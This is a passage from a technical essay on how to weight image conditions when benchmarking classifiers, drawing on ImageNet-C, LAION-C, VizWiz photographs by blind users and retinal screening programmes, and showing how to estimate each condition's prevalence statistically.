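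Operational testing has a weakness too. When a program fails extremely rarely, testing it on inputs from ordinary use will reveal almost no faults. Deliberate probing is then the only practical way to find more, but it can't measure how reliable the repaired program is.

ImageNet-C looks like debug testing, because its makers chose the conditions and gave each the same number of images. But most people use it to compare finished classifiers, and rarely to repair them. Developers can rarely work out what to change in a neural network from a single misclassified image, and they expect some mistakes from any network. Frankl and colleagues consider debug testing indefensible for assessing a finished product. The software literature therefore supports frequency weights for comparing classifiers, though developers can still look for weaknesses wherever they suspect them.

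*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining the two approaches. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a network misclassifies even though it classifies the original correctly. Zhao and colleagues call it "operational" if it also has a relatively high chance of turning up in use. This is a stricter requirement than looking realistic, because a sharp photograph of a camel in a supermarket looks realistic but very few users will ever take one.

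Zhao and colleagues propose a repeating process. The tester estimates the operational profile, picks starting images that are both common and likely to lie near mistakes, and searches around each for natural-looking failures. The developer then retrains the network on those failures, the tester measures its reliability, and the search starts again. The paper is a research plan without experiments, and the whole plan depends on estimating the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate a probability for every image. They would settle for estimates over small groups of similar images, with naturalness as a substitute for probability within each group.

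### Conditions chosen because they are rare

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to estimate error in use, but also to test classifiers on "novel corruptions", such as a new Instagram filter, which people handle easily. Their rules let researchers train a network on any other images, but discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it. Common conditions are less suitable for this test, because developers can collect examples of them and train on them.

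In 2019 common corruptions could serve both purposes, but they are no longer new to networks trained on images from the web. Li and colleagues made LAION-C to try to restore that novelty. They took 273 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", and applied six artificial distortions at five intensities, which produced 131,040 images. Besides the mosaics and checkerboards mentioned earlier, the distortions include overlaid shapes, pasted-on image patches ("stickers"), and pictures redrawn as short vertical lines. To check that these are unusual, they measured how far the dataset is from the web-scraped LAION collection, using a standard distance based on the features a neural network extracts. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

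The best model, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, classified 67.5% of the images correctly. GPT-4o scored 54.1% on a subset of them, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Guessing would give about 6%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened booth. Each student saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds each, and after each one had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The students scored 47.0% on average. The next table compares the best student and the best model on each distortion, in per cent.

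| Distortion | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitches (shifted strips and colours) | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 |

The best human scores average 55.2% across the six rows, but they come from different people, because each student saw only two of the distortions. Models outperform people by the most where something covers the object or the lighting alternates. The stickers hide 66% to 92% of the object on average, depending on the intensity, and Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise some of these images from the background. Using the background would help in deployment only where it is a reliable clue to the object.

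When Li and colleagues trained one of the stronger models on images with LAION-C's six distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. Most of the model's errors had therefore come from unfamiliarity with the distortions, and the benchmark no longer tests performance on unfamiliar images once developers train on them. Across 40 models, the rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. If there are no ties, about one pair of models in six is ranked in the opposite order on the two benchmarks, so the weights given to familiar and unfamiliar conditions can affect the overall ranking.

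Novelty is a good reason to ignore frequency when the aim is to study how classifiers handle the unexpected. It justifies ImageNet-C's equal weights less well for models trained on web images. Frequency also matters when someone uses a novelty score to choose a classifier. If one image in 1,000 shows something unfamiliar, a 20-point advantage on such images lowers the overall error by only 0.02 points.

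### Rare conditions that do great harm

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Frankl and colleagues do the same, noting in a footnote that they measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure. A rare condition can still deserve a large weight if mistakes under it are especially harmful, and its error rate may also be high. Littlewood and Strigini note that code for recovering from hardware failures or corrupted data often fails, and that ordinary use rarely tests it.

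The usual answer is to weight by risk. If each image falls under exactly one condition $k$, with ordinary images as one of the conditions, the expected harm per image is

$$R(f) = \sum_k \pi_k\, e_k\, h_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the prevalence of the condition, $e_k$ the classifier's error on it, and $h_k$ the average harm of one mistake. Car safety engineers reason similarly when they rate how often a driving situation arises as well as how badly it can end.

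Suppose a classifier uses camera images to check whether a railway crossing is clear, and its mistakes are 50 times as harmful in dense fog as in good visibility. In good visibility, a train driver may notice an obstacle that the classifier missed, but the driver can't do so in dense fog.

| Condition | Share of images | Harm per mistake | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
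| Rain | 9% | 2 | 4% | 5% |
| Dense fog | 1% | 50 | 30% | 10% |
| **Expected error** | | | **1.56%** | **1.90%** |
| **Expected harm per 100 images** | | | **16.6** | **7.3** |

Classifier A makes fewer mistakes but causes more than twice the harm. Mistakes on foggy images account for 90% of A's harm, although only one image in 100 is foggy.

An equal average over the three conditions would also favour B, but it would do so even at a crossing that never has fog. Under the risk formula, A would be the better choice, despite the factor of 50, if fog affected fewer than about one image in 1,600 and ordinary images made up the difference. Severe consequences make a rare condition more important, but its frequency still matters, and estimating that frequency badly does more harm.

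The harm figures are hard to set because they involve judgements about values as well as facts. They also depend on the kind of mistake. Reporting a clear crossing as blocked delays a train, while reporting a blocked one as clear may kill someone. A careful analysis would therefore assign a harm to each pair of true and predicted labels. The example doesn't need an exact figure, because B does less harm as long as a mistake in fog is more than about 3.2 times as bad as one in ordinary conditions.

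Littlewood and Strigini recommend stricter reliability targets, and correspondingly more tests, where failures are more serious. Extra test images of fog need not distort the score if the evaluator restores the proper weights when computing it.

### Small groups of users

Frequency weights also favour the conditions that most users encounter. Suppose an app that identifies medicines from photographs misidentifies 10% of sharp pictures and 50% of blurred ones. For 98% of its users, 5% of pictures are blurred. The other 2% have a hand tremor, and 60% of their pictures are blurred. If everyone takes the same number of pictures, the overall error is 12.4%, but the error for people with a tremor is 34%.

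The average also understates the benefit of improvements that would help this group. Halving the error on blurred pictures would lower the average error by 1.5 points, but the error for people with a tremor by 15 points. A developer who looks only at the average may well work on something else.

The remedy is to apply frequency weights within each group. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a car whose drivers accelerate and change gear differently, so that the same model fails at different rates for different people. They suggest that a manufacturer will often want assurance both that the average failure rate is low and that no environment is so much worse than average that the product is unsuitable there. Koh and colleagues applied a similar idea in WILDS by scoring a satellite-image model on its worst region, Africa.

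This requires more measurement, because someone has to identify the groups and collect enough images from each, and the smallest groups supply the fewest images. If nobody thinks to treat users with tremor as a separate group, their results are averaged with everyone else's. A worst-group score based on a few dozen images can also vary widely, so it should be reported with its uncertainty.

### One benchmark for many deployments

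Thousands of researchers use ImageNet-C, and it isn't tied to any one deployment. Conditions that are common at a harbour camera are rare in a hospital, so no single set of frequencies could have suited every user. The benchmark's equal weights at least avoid favouring one user over another.

They still amount to a claim about some deployment, though probably not one that exists. An alternative is to average over real deployments. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a company can use an average profile to predict the total number of failures across all its installations, but that an average over other plants is useless for licensing a particular dangerous plant, because the regulator wants a prediction for that plant. With images, another difficulty is that a phone app may process a thousand times as many pictures as a clinic. If every picture counted equally, the average would be almost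 the same as the app's own profile.

A better solution is to leave the weighting to the reader. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring reliability separately for each mode of operation. Anyone who knows how much time a new installation spends in each mode can then calculate its overall reliability without further tests. The equivalent for a classifier is a table of error rates by condition and severity, which readers can weight by how often each combination occurs in their own deployment. Readers who don't know these frequencies still know that the overall error rate will lie between the lowest and highest rates in the table.

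Weighting by frequency works only if the classifier's error rate within each condition is the same in the benchmark as in deployment, an assumption that Littlewood and Strigini state. This assumption often fails for images. Harbour fog, for example, may be thicker than the fog in the benchmark, or may mostly surround ships, which the classifier gets wrong more often than cars. Finer categories reduce the problem but require more test images.

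Sometimes a single score is unavoidable, for instance on a leaderboard. Its makers can then publish the weights and show how much the ranking depends on them.

### Conditions that people choose in order to fool a classifier

Deploying a classifier can change how often shifts occur. Littlewood and Strigini observe that new business software prompts people to use it in ways its designers never imagined. Users of a photo app may learn to avoid dim rooms, which makes dark pictures rarer. People who want a classifier to fail will instead look for the conditions it handles worst. Zhao and colleagues leave malicious attackers out of their method because attackers' behaviour is hard to predict with a probability distribution.

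Some counts exist for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Some detectors compare a page's appearance with the real site's. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces figures that Apruzzese and colleagues published in 2023 for 100 real phishing pages that a commercial detector had handled poorly. Two researchers examined the pages and sorted the apparent evasive strategies into 11 categories. They recorded cropping on 20 pages. The most common category had 25 pages and the least common had three. The counts add up to 147, which means many pages fell into more than one category.

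The sample contains only pages the detector handled poorly, so these figures don't show how common each strategy is among all phishing pages. If cropping occurs on 20% of all phishing pages, the detector fails on cropped pages no more often than on the rest, but if it occurs on 2%, the detector fails on them ten times as often as average. The strategies are also guesses. As Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, only the attackers could confirm what they intended, and something else on the page may have caused the failure.

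A much larger collection doesn't provide the frequencies either. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, gathered phishing pages between July 2021 and July 2023 and had 2,160,933 left after cleaning. They grouped these by appearance into 4,190 clusters, a fifth of which held four fifths of the pages. To save time and stop a few very common designs from dominating the evaluation, they kept at most 1,000 pages from each cluster, which left 451,514. In effect, they chose flatter weights, and their data can't show how often users meet each design.

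Even perfect counts would describe only the attackers' response to the detectors of that period. If a developer fixes the most common weakness, attackers can move to another, and last year's frequencies will then give too much weight to a solved problem. A cautious evaluator can treat the two kinds of image separately. If a share $\alpha$ comes from attackers, and the rest shows each condition $k$ with prevalence $\pi_k$, the expected error is at most

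$$(1-\alpha)\sum_k \pi_k\, e_k + \alpha \max_k e_k$$

where the maximum runs over the conditions attackers can produce. With 2% of images from attackers, an error of 5% on the others and a worst-case error of 60%, the bound is 6.1%. It is probably pessimistic for phishing, since the page also has to convince a human victim, and no single category covered more than a quarter of the 100 pages. For a wildlife camera, $\alpha$ is close to zero and ordinary prevalence is enough.

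### Which purpose calls for which weights

A buyer or regulator who wants to know how many mistakes a classifier will make in one place should weight conditions by their prevalence there, and include ordinary images. If some mistakes do much more harm than others, the weight should be prevalence times harm. If a product has to work for every group of users, the evaluator should score each group separately on its own images and base the decision on the worst score. If attackers control the images, the evaluator should use the worst condition the attackers can realistically produce.

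Researchers who study how classifiers handle unfamiliar conditions can't weight those conditions by past frequency. They can reasonably weight clearly different conditions equally, as long as the classifiers haven't trained on them. Developers can test wherever they expect errors, then use prevalence and harm to decide what to fix first. Because all these groups use public benchmarks, benchmark makers should publish the error for every condition and severity, whichever average they choose as the headline score.

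## Counting departures by hand in users' photographs and clinic images

The most direct way to estimate prevalences for weighting conditions is to look at a random sample of the images a classifier receives and count how many show each condition. Large counts exist for an app that describes photographs to blind people and for clinics that photograph the retina, probably because a bad picture causes immediate problems in both settings.

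### How to count

The evaluator draws at random from every image that reached the classifier over some period, before any filter has removed the bad ones. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* for a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. About once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, they drew roughly 400 images at random from everything the system had processed. Spreading the draws over the year matters for outdoor cameras too, since a sample taken only in summer contains no snow.

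Each condition then needs a definition that two strangers would apply the same way. "Too dark to read the label" is better than "dark" because it refers to the task.

Several people label each image without seeing one another's answers, and a rule fixed in advance combines their votes into a single label. Their disagreements show how clear the definition is. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

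Finally, the evaluator reports the share with a confidence interval. If $k$ of $n$ images show the condition, the estimate is $\hat\pi = k/n$ and the 95% interval is roughly

$$\hat\pi \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}{n}}$$

With 50 blurred images in 1,000, the estimate is 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The formula is inaccurate when $k$ is below about ten, but statistical software can compute exact intervals instead.

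It also assumes that the images are independent, which photographs by one person rarely are. Someone with a scratched lens sends scratched pictures every day. If each person contributes $m$ images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two images from the same person, the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. Suppose the 1,000 images came from 50 people who sent 20 each, with $\rho = 0.1$. They are then worth about 345, and the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points.

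### What an empty count means

Suppose none of the $n$ images shows fog. The estimate is zero, but fog may simply be too rare to have turned up. If its true prevalence is $\pi$, the probability that $n$ independent images all miss it is $(1-\pi)^n$. The largest prevalence still compatible with the empty count, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-\pi)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

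By the statistical rule of three, the prevalence of fog could still be as high as 1% after 300 images without any, and as high as 0.1% after 3,000.

In the earlier example of a railway crossing, the choice between two classifiers depended on whether fog affected more or less than one image in 1,600. A reviewer who found no fog would need to have checked about 4,800 images to conclude that it was rarer than that. The images would have to come from the whole year, because 4,800 frames from one clear week wouldn't show how often fog occurs in other weeks.

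Estimating how often a rare condition occurs takes more labelling than setting an upper bound on its frequency. If $k$ cases are found, the estimate's relative error is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ at 95% confidence, so getting within a fifth of the true value takes around 100 cases. For a condition that affects one image in 1,000, finding that many requires labelling about 100,000 images.

Such precision is often unnecessary because such a rare condition barely changes the overall error rate. It matters when mistakes under that condition do great harm, as in dense fog at the crossing. Camera settings and weather records can then help find likely cases with less work, though someone still has to check them against the pictures.

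### Photographs taken by blind people

*Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) counts flaws in 39,181 photographs that blind people took with VizWiz, a phone app that sends pictures to remote helpers. About 83% of the pictures came with a question, and the rest were sent for a description. The photographers couldn't see how their pictures had turned out, so flaws are probably much more common in them than in sighted users' pictures.

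The collection excludes photographs that researchers could not publish and those in which they had masked private details. It is therefore not a random sample of everything users sent, and letters and medicine labels may be under-represented.

Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, examined each photograph. They either described it in a sentence or pressed a button to say they couldn't recognise the content. Then they ticked "none" or every flaw they saw: blur, too bright, too dark, something blocking the view, bad framing, a picture that needs rotating, or "other". Chiu and colleagues accepted a label if at least two of the five chose it.

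By their count, 51.6% of the photographs had a quality flaw and 14.8% were unrecognisable. The most common flaws were bad framing (55.6%) and blur (41.0%), followed by needing rotation (17.5%). No other flaw reached 6%.

In these figures, the share of badly framed photographs (55.6%) is higher than the share with any flaw (51.6%) because of the voting rule. Chiu and colleagues calculated the 51.6% by subtracting the photographs with an accepted "no flaws" label from the total. But if two workers vote for "no flaws" and the other three vote for bad framing, both labels are accepted. The share with at least one accepted flaw must therefore be at least 55.6%.

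The voting rule affects the rate of unrecognisable photographs even more. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports how many of the five workers flagged each picture as unrecognisable. Adding up these counts gives the rate under every possible rule.

| Workers who must call a photograph unrecognisable | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| At least one of five | 31.5% |
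| At least two | 14.8% |
| At least three | 8.9% |
| At least four | 5.3% |
| All five | 2.2% |

With so many photographs, the sampling error on the 14.8% is less than half a percentage point either way, but the choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of 14. No row gives the true rate, because people differ in what they can make out.

Some rare flaws make a photograph unrecognisable far more often than common ones do. Just over 40% of the photographs with an obstruction or bad lighting were unrecognisable, against 8.3% of those that needed rotating. Blur and bad framing each appeared in about 71% of the unrecognisable photographs, but largely because they are so common in photographs overall. The published shares imply that about a quarter of blurred photographs and a fifth of badly framed ones were unrecognisable.

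Flaws also tend to occur together. For each pair, Chiu and colleagues computed an index

$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{P(B)}$$

which is positive when flaw $B$ is more common in photographs with flaw $A$ than in those without it. Nearly every pair had a positive index, including "too bright" and "too dark". Both labels applied to 0.53% of the photographs, compared with the 0.30% one would expect if they were unrelated. In a dark room, the phone switches on its flash and the user, unaware of it, takes a picture with a glaring spot in the middle of blackness. Chiu and colleagues also treat the index as a measure of causality, but it shows only association, and a third factor such as a dim room can produce both flaws.

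Because of these overlaps, the shares add up to 129% and can't serve directly as the weights in a benchmark score. Bad framing, the most common flaw in these photographs, is not among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and neither are rotation and obstruction, so all three have a weight of zero in the mCE. Three of the 15 are types of noise, which wasn't on the workers' list. Workers could have written it in under "other", but two or more chose that label for only 0.8% of photographs. Noise may be more common than that, since people given a ready-made list seldom add to it.

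Each worker earned 13.2 cents per photograph. With five workers per photograph, that is 66 cents each, or about $26,000 for the collection. At the same rate, the 100,000 images needed to measure a one-in-a-thousand condition would cost $66,000, although labels without captions should be cheaper.

### What the flaws cost a classifier

A frequency-weighted score depends on classifiers' accuracy as well as prevalence. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari turned part of the VizWiz collection into a test for ImageNet classifiers. The test, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and they ran 100 models on it.

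For the test, they kept photographs in which at least two of the five captions named a candidate object, then had three more workers confirm what was there. This excluded photographs that nobody could describe, so every flaw is somewhat rarer in the test than in the full collection, as the table shows. The loss is the typical drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from photographs labelled flawless to those with the flaw. The last column multiplies the loss by the flaw's prevalence in the full collection.

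| Flaw | Share of full collection | Share of labelled test photographs | Loss of accuracy | Prevalence × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | 52.5% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Blur | 41.0% | 35.4% | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 15.6% | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| Too dark | 5.6% | 4.0% | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 4.5% | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Obstruction | 3.6% | 2.4% | 17.5 | 0.6 |

Obstructions reduce accuracy the most per affected photograph, but bad framing is more common and reduces it about seven times as much over the whole collection. A developer who looked only at the loss per photograph would therefore work on the wrong flaw first. These totals, each a flaw's frequency multiplied by its accuracy loss, are rough. One can't add them because a photograph may have several flaws, and Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari warn that they had few dark, bright or obstructed pictures (287, 320 and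 169).

The losses are probably too small as well, because the groups of flawless and flawed photographs overlap. Of the 7,147 test photographs with flaw labels, 3,949 have an accepted "no flaws" label and 5,193 have at least one flaw, so at least 1,995 must belong to both groups.

Visible flaws explain only part of the models' drop in accuracy on VizWiz photographs. VOLO, the best of the 100 models, has an accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet, 59.7% on the flawless VizWiz photographs and 51.8% on the flawed ones. Most of the drop is therefore present even without a labelled flaw. It may reflect cluttered rooms, unusual versions of familiar objects or differences in how the two datasets assign labels. A count of flaws misses whatever causes it, because nobody had defined a condition for it.

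Progress on artificial corruptions also carried over only partly to users' photographs. Among 90 of the models, a ten-point improvement on ImageNet-C's blurs was associated with an improvement of about four points on the blurred VizWiz photographs.

A simple comparison also attributes to each flaw the effects of other flaws that accompany it. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) used regression to separate these effects for 25 versions of CLIP. On VizWiz-Classification, blur alone lowered accuracy by only one point on average, rotation and bad lighting by eight each, and obstruction by 14. Other flaws in the blurred photographs may therefore account for much of the six-point difference in the table, although the models differ. The effect of blur evidently depends on the dataset, since it lowered accuracy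 by 11 points on ORBIT, a set of videos that blind people recorded of their own belongings. Bad lighting lowered accuracy on ORBIT by 23 points.

Many apps for blind people now use vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in ordinary text. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right product, brand and variety, since a user with an allergy needs to know whether a tin holds pears or peaches.

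| Model | No flaws | One flaw | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 was right 74.9% of the time across all flawed photographs. Newer, more capable models may do better. The two strongest models tested here differ little on clean pictures, and a test without flawed ones would have missed most of their shortfall from perfect accuracy.

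GPT-4.1's 25% error on flawed photographs should not be weighted by the finding that 51.6% of photographs are flawed, because the two figures define "flawed" differently. A photograph belongs to the 51.6% if fewer than two of five workers called it flawless. For the 25% figure, Garg and colleagues required four or five workers to agree on a flaw, and they left out pictures that most workers couldn't recognise. They also kept only photographs with text in them, and of the 14,398 that remained, 44% fell between their flawed and flawless groups. Those pictures are presumably milder cases, so multiplying the two figures would overstate the error on recognisable photographs.

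### A smaller count with other definitions

In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) asked 16 blind and low-vision people to use a photo-description app for two weeks and keep a diary. They analysed 316 entries. By their count, 92% of the photographs were clear, about half showed the whole subject unobstructed, and 64% were poorly lit.

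The VizWiz workers found almost the reverse, with 41% of photographs blurred but only about 10% too dark or too bright. Part of the gap must come from the definitions. Chiu and colleagues asked whether a picture was too dark or too bright, while Gonzalez and colleagues counted any uneven light that cast shadows on the subject. Many of the photographs that Gonzalez and colleagues counted as poorly lit, such as a sharp picture of wall decorations with a shadow across them, would pass as normal under the VizWiz instructions. Newer phones and the training session each participant had before the study might explain some of the difference in blur.

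The sample is also effectively smaller than 316 photographs, because only 16 people took them, about 20 each. The margin of error on the 64% would be about five percentage points if the photographs were independent, but about nine if photographs from the same person had a correlation of 0.1. Two researchers coded 30 entries separately, compared notes, and then divided up the rest, so most of the labels reflect one person's judgement. About one entry in eight was a test of the app, and participants had to send at least one picture a day whether or not they needed help.

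Another choice is whether to count photographs or tasks. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people by Garg and colleagues, 63% said they usually needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted. If the first two are blurred and the third is sharp, two thirds of the photographs are blurred but the user still gets an answer. Prevalence per photograph is the right measure for predicting how many pictures a classifier will get wrong, but predicting how many people will go without help requires prevalence per task.

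### Ungradable photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye, and a person or an algorithm grades the picture. If the picture is too poor to grade, the clinic has to repeat it or refer the patient. Clinics therefore record the share of ungradable images, which measures how often one broadly defined problem, poor image quality, occurs.

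The rates vary enormously. Besides the Indian sites, the table draws on three studies. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) covers Moga, a district in Punjab. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues, 2025) covers the Canary Islands programme Retisalud. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) covers a hospital in Liberia.

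| Programme | What the study counted | Ungradable to people | Ungradable to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 sites in India | 4,537 images, one per patient | 13.1% | 20.9% |
| Moga, India | 686 eyes | 7.3% | 0.6% |
| Retisalud, Canary Islands | 1,996 images | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Monrovia, Liberia | 3,164 images | 26.7% | not compared |

The Retisalud figure is less precise than it looks because all four ungradable images came from one patient, who had advanced cataract (clouding of the lens). The team took four images of each of 499 patients, so the count is effectively one patient in 499. The upper end of its 95% interval is 1.1%, still far below the rates in the other programmes.

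Equipment explains some of the spread, but probably not most of it. Retisalud, in the Canary Islands, used a single tabletop camera under identical lighting throughout, while the Liberian hospital used a smartphone-based one. But Retisalud's camera model was also one of the three used at the 45 Indian sites.

The room and the staff seem to matter more. In the Punjab project, bad lighting and power problems at first made 26% of images ungradable. The team sealed the windows to make a darkroom, had patients sit in it for at least two minutes so their pupils widened, and gave the optometrists 15 days of training. The 7.3% comes from after these changes, so a clinic that bought the same camera without the darkroom could expect a rate closer to 26%.

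The share of unusable images also varies between groups of patients. At the 45 sites, the algorithm rejected 32.5% of the images from people over 60 and 14.9% of the rest. Age can't explain the low rate at Retisalud, though, because its patients were the oldest of the four groups, with a mean age of 65. In Liberia, 11.7% of the people in the final group had no gradable eye, but among those with known diabetes the figure was 35% (28 of 80). Diabetes screening programmes are meant for people with diabetes, so the rate for general outpatients would badly understate the share of their patients with no gradable eye.

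That 11.7% also depends on Sam and colleagues' earlier exclusion of 232 people whose eyes they could not photograph well enough, 198 of them because of dense cataract alone. The 26.7% in the table includes these people's images. Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus. Graders are most likely to disagree on borderline images, so the 13.1% may be too high or too low.

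Definitions of a poor image differ between studies, and even within one. On the same photographs from the 45 sites, graders judged 13.1% too poor for grading retinopathy and 18.1% too poor for detecting swelling at the centre of the retina. In Moga, a picture passed if at least 80% of it was visible and the finer vessels were clear. The Liberian graders used a stricter definition, with three quality grades of which they accepted only the best. Two of them agreed on 106 of 120 images (kappa 0.81), so they could apply it consistently.

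The algorithms also have thresholds, which their developers set for their own reasons. The system at the 45 sites was designed to reject doubtful images so that its diagnostic part would receive only good ones. In Moga the algorithm accepted nearly everything, including all 21 eyes that had cataracts and that people judged ungradable. By the algorithms' counts, bad images were about 36 times as common at the 45 sites as in Moga, but by the human counts they were not quite twice as common.

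### Correcting an automatic count

An algorithm can still be a useful counter if someone has measured its mistakes. Let its sensitivity $Se$ be the share of truly ungradable images that it flags, and its specificity $Sp$ the share of gradable images that it leaves alone. If the true prevalence is $\pi$, the share it flags is

$$r = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for $\pi$ gives

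$$\pi = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a blur detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and flags 15% of images. The corrected prevalence is $0.10/0.85$, or 11.8%.

Correcting the flagged share for the detector's mistakes multiplies any error in that share by 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that factor is about 1.2, a small increase. Chiu and colleagues trained a network to detect image flaws, and its published scores give a factor of about 1.5 for blur and 2.6 for obstructions. If sensitivity and specificity add up to one, the detector flags good and bad images equally often, so its count doesn't show how many images are bad.

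Moga comes close to that. Graders found 50 ungradable eyes among the 686, and the algorithm flagged four of them and none of the 636 gradable ones. (Duggal and colleagues treat "gradable" as the positive result, so the 8% they report as specificity is the sensitivity here.) With $r = 4/686$, $Se = 0.08$ and $Sp = 1$,

$$\pi = \frac{0.0058 + 1 - 1}{0.08 + 1 - 1} = \frac{0.0058}{0.08} \approx 7.3\%$$

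This estimate necessarily matches the human count because the sensitivity was calculated from the same eyes. The formula is useful only at a new clinic where nobody has graded the images by hand, but there, dividing by 0.08 multiplies any error in the flagged rate by 12.5. If the algorithm flagged six eyes in 1,000, the estimate would be 7.5%. Four more flags, which could easily happen by chance, would raise it to 12.5%.

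The sensitivity is uncertain because it is based on four successes in 50. Its exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%. With the Moga flag rate, the lower limit gives a prevalence of 26% and the upper limit gives 3%.

False alarms could distort the estimate even more. The algorithm raised none on 636 gradable eyes, but by the rule of three its false alarm rate could still be as high as $3/636$, or 0.47%. Using that rate in the formula lowers the estimate from 7.3% to 1.5%, because most of the four flags could then be mistakes. With slightly fewer flags, the corrected prevalence would be negative.

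The correction also assumes that the algorithm's error rates are the same in the new clinic. In Moga it flagged none of the 21 ungradable eyes with cataracts and four of the other 29 ungradable eyes. A clinic with more cataract patients would have more ungradable eyes, but the algorithm's sensitivity would be lower, so it might flag no more of them than it did in Moga. Checking its sensitivity in the new clinic requires grading a random sample of that clinic's images by hand, including images the algorithm accepted.

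With a detector this weak, the hand-graded sample gives a better estimate. Grading all 686 eyes gave 7.3%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, or slightly more because the eyes came in pairs. A good detector, however, can run on every image, and people need to check only enough of them to keep the estimates of its sensitivity and specificity up to date.

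## Camera settings, scene labels and weather records as indirect evidence

Counting by hand gets expensive for rare conditions, but other people may already keep records that bear on them. Cameras store their settings in each picture file, researchers have labelled what appears in existing datasets, and weather services log fog. These are not counts of image conditions, so an evaluator needs one more step to get from a record to a prevalence. If $r$ stands for a recorded value, such as a camera setting or an hour with fog, then

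$$\pi_k = \sum_r P(r)\,P(k \mid r)$$

The record gives $P(r)$, how often a value $r$ occurs. Someone still has to look at pictures to find $P(k \mid r)$, the share of pictures with that value that show condition $k$. Suppose an app's users take 5% of the photographs they send with a high-sensitivity setting. If 40% of those look noisy, and 1% of the rest do, the prevalence of noise is about 3%. Counting every high-sensitivity photograph as noisy, and no others, would give 5%.

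### Camera settings

Two camera settings are relevant to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The ISO number describes how strongly the camera amplifies the light it receives, and high values in dim light make noise more visible. The exposure time is how long the sensor collects light, and anything that moves during that time appears blurred.

*Places in the Wild* (Greene, 2026) reports ISO and exposure time for 67,574 photographs of 810 places within reach of New York City, taken with a 45-megapixel Canon camera on automatic settings. The ISO was between 100 and 400 for 73% of the photographs. Greene describes 90% of the exposures as faster than 1/60 second, but that 90% probably includes exposures of exactly 1/60, the most common value. The median was 1/80, normally the next faster setting on such a camera. If 90% were faster than 1/60, at least 40% would have to be at exactly 1/80, and 1/80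 would be the most common value instead.

Judging by the ISO values, at most 27% of the photographs are likely to be noisy, but Greene also estimated noise from the pixels and found it much rarer. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the noise had a standard deviation of 0.008 in the median photograph and 0.07 in the noisiest. The code for ImageNet-C starts its Gaussian noise at 0.08 in each colour channel, or about 0.05 after conversion to greyscale, so even the noisiest photograph would fall between the two mildest of the benchmark's five levels. Shrinking a 45-megapixel picture for a classifier averages hundreds of pixels into one, which would remove most of the noise.

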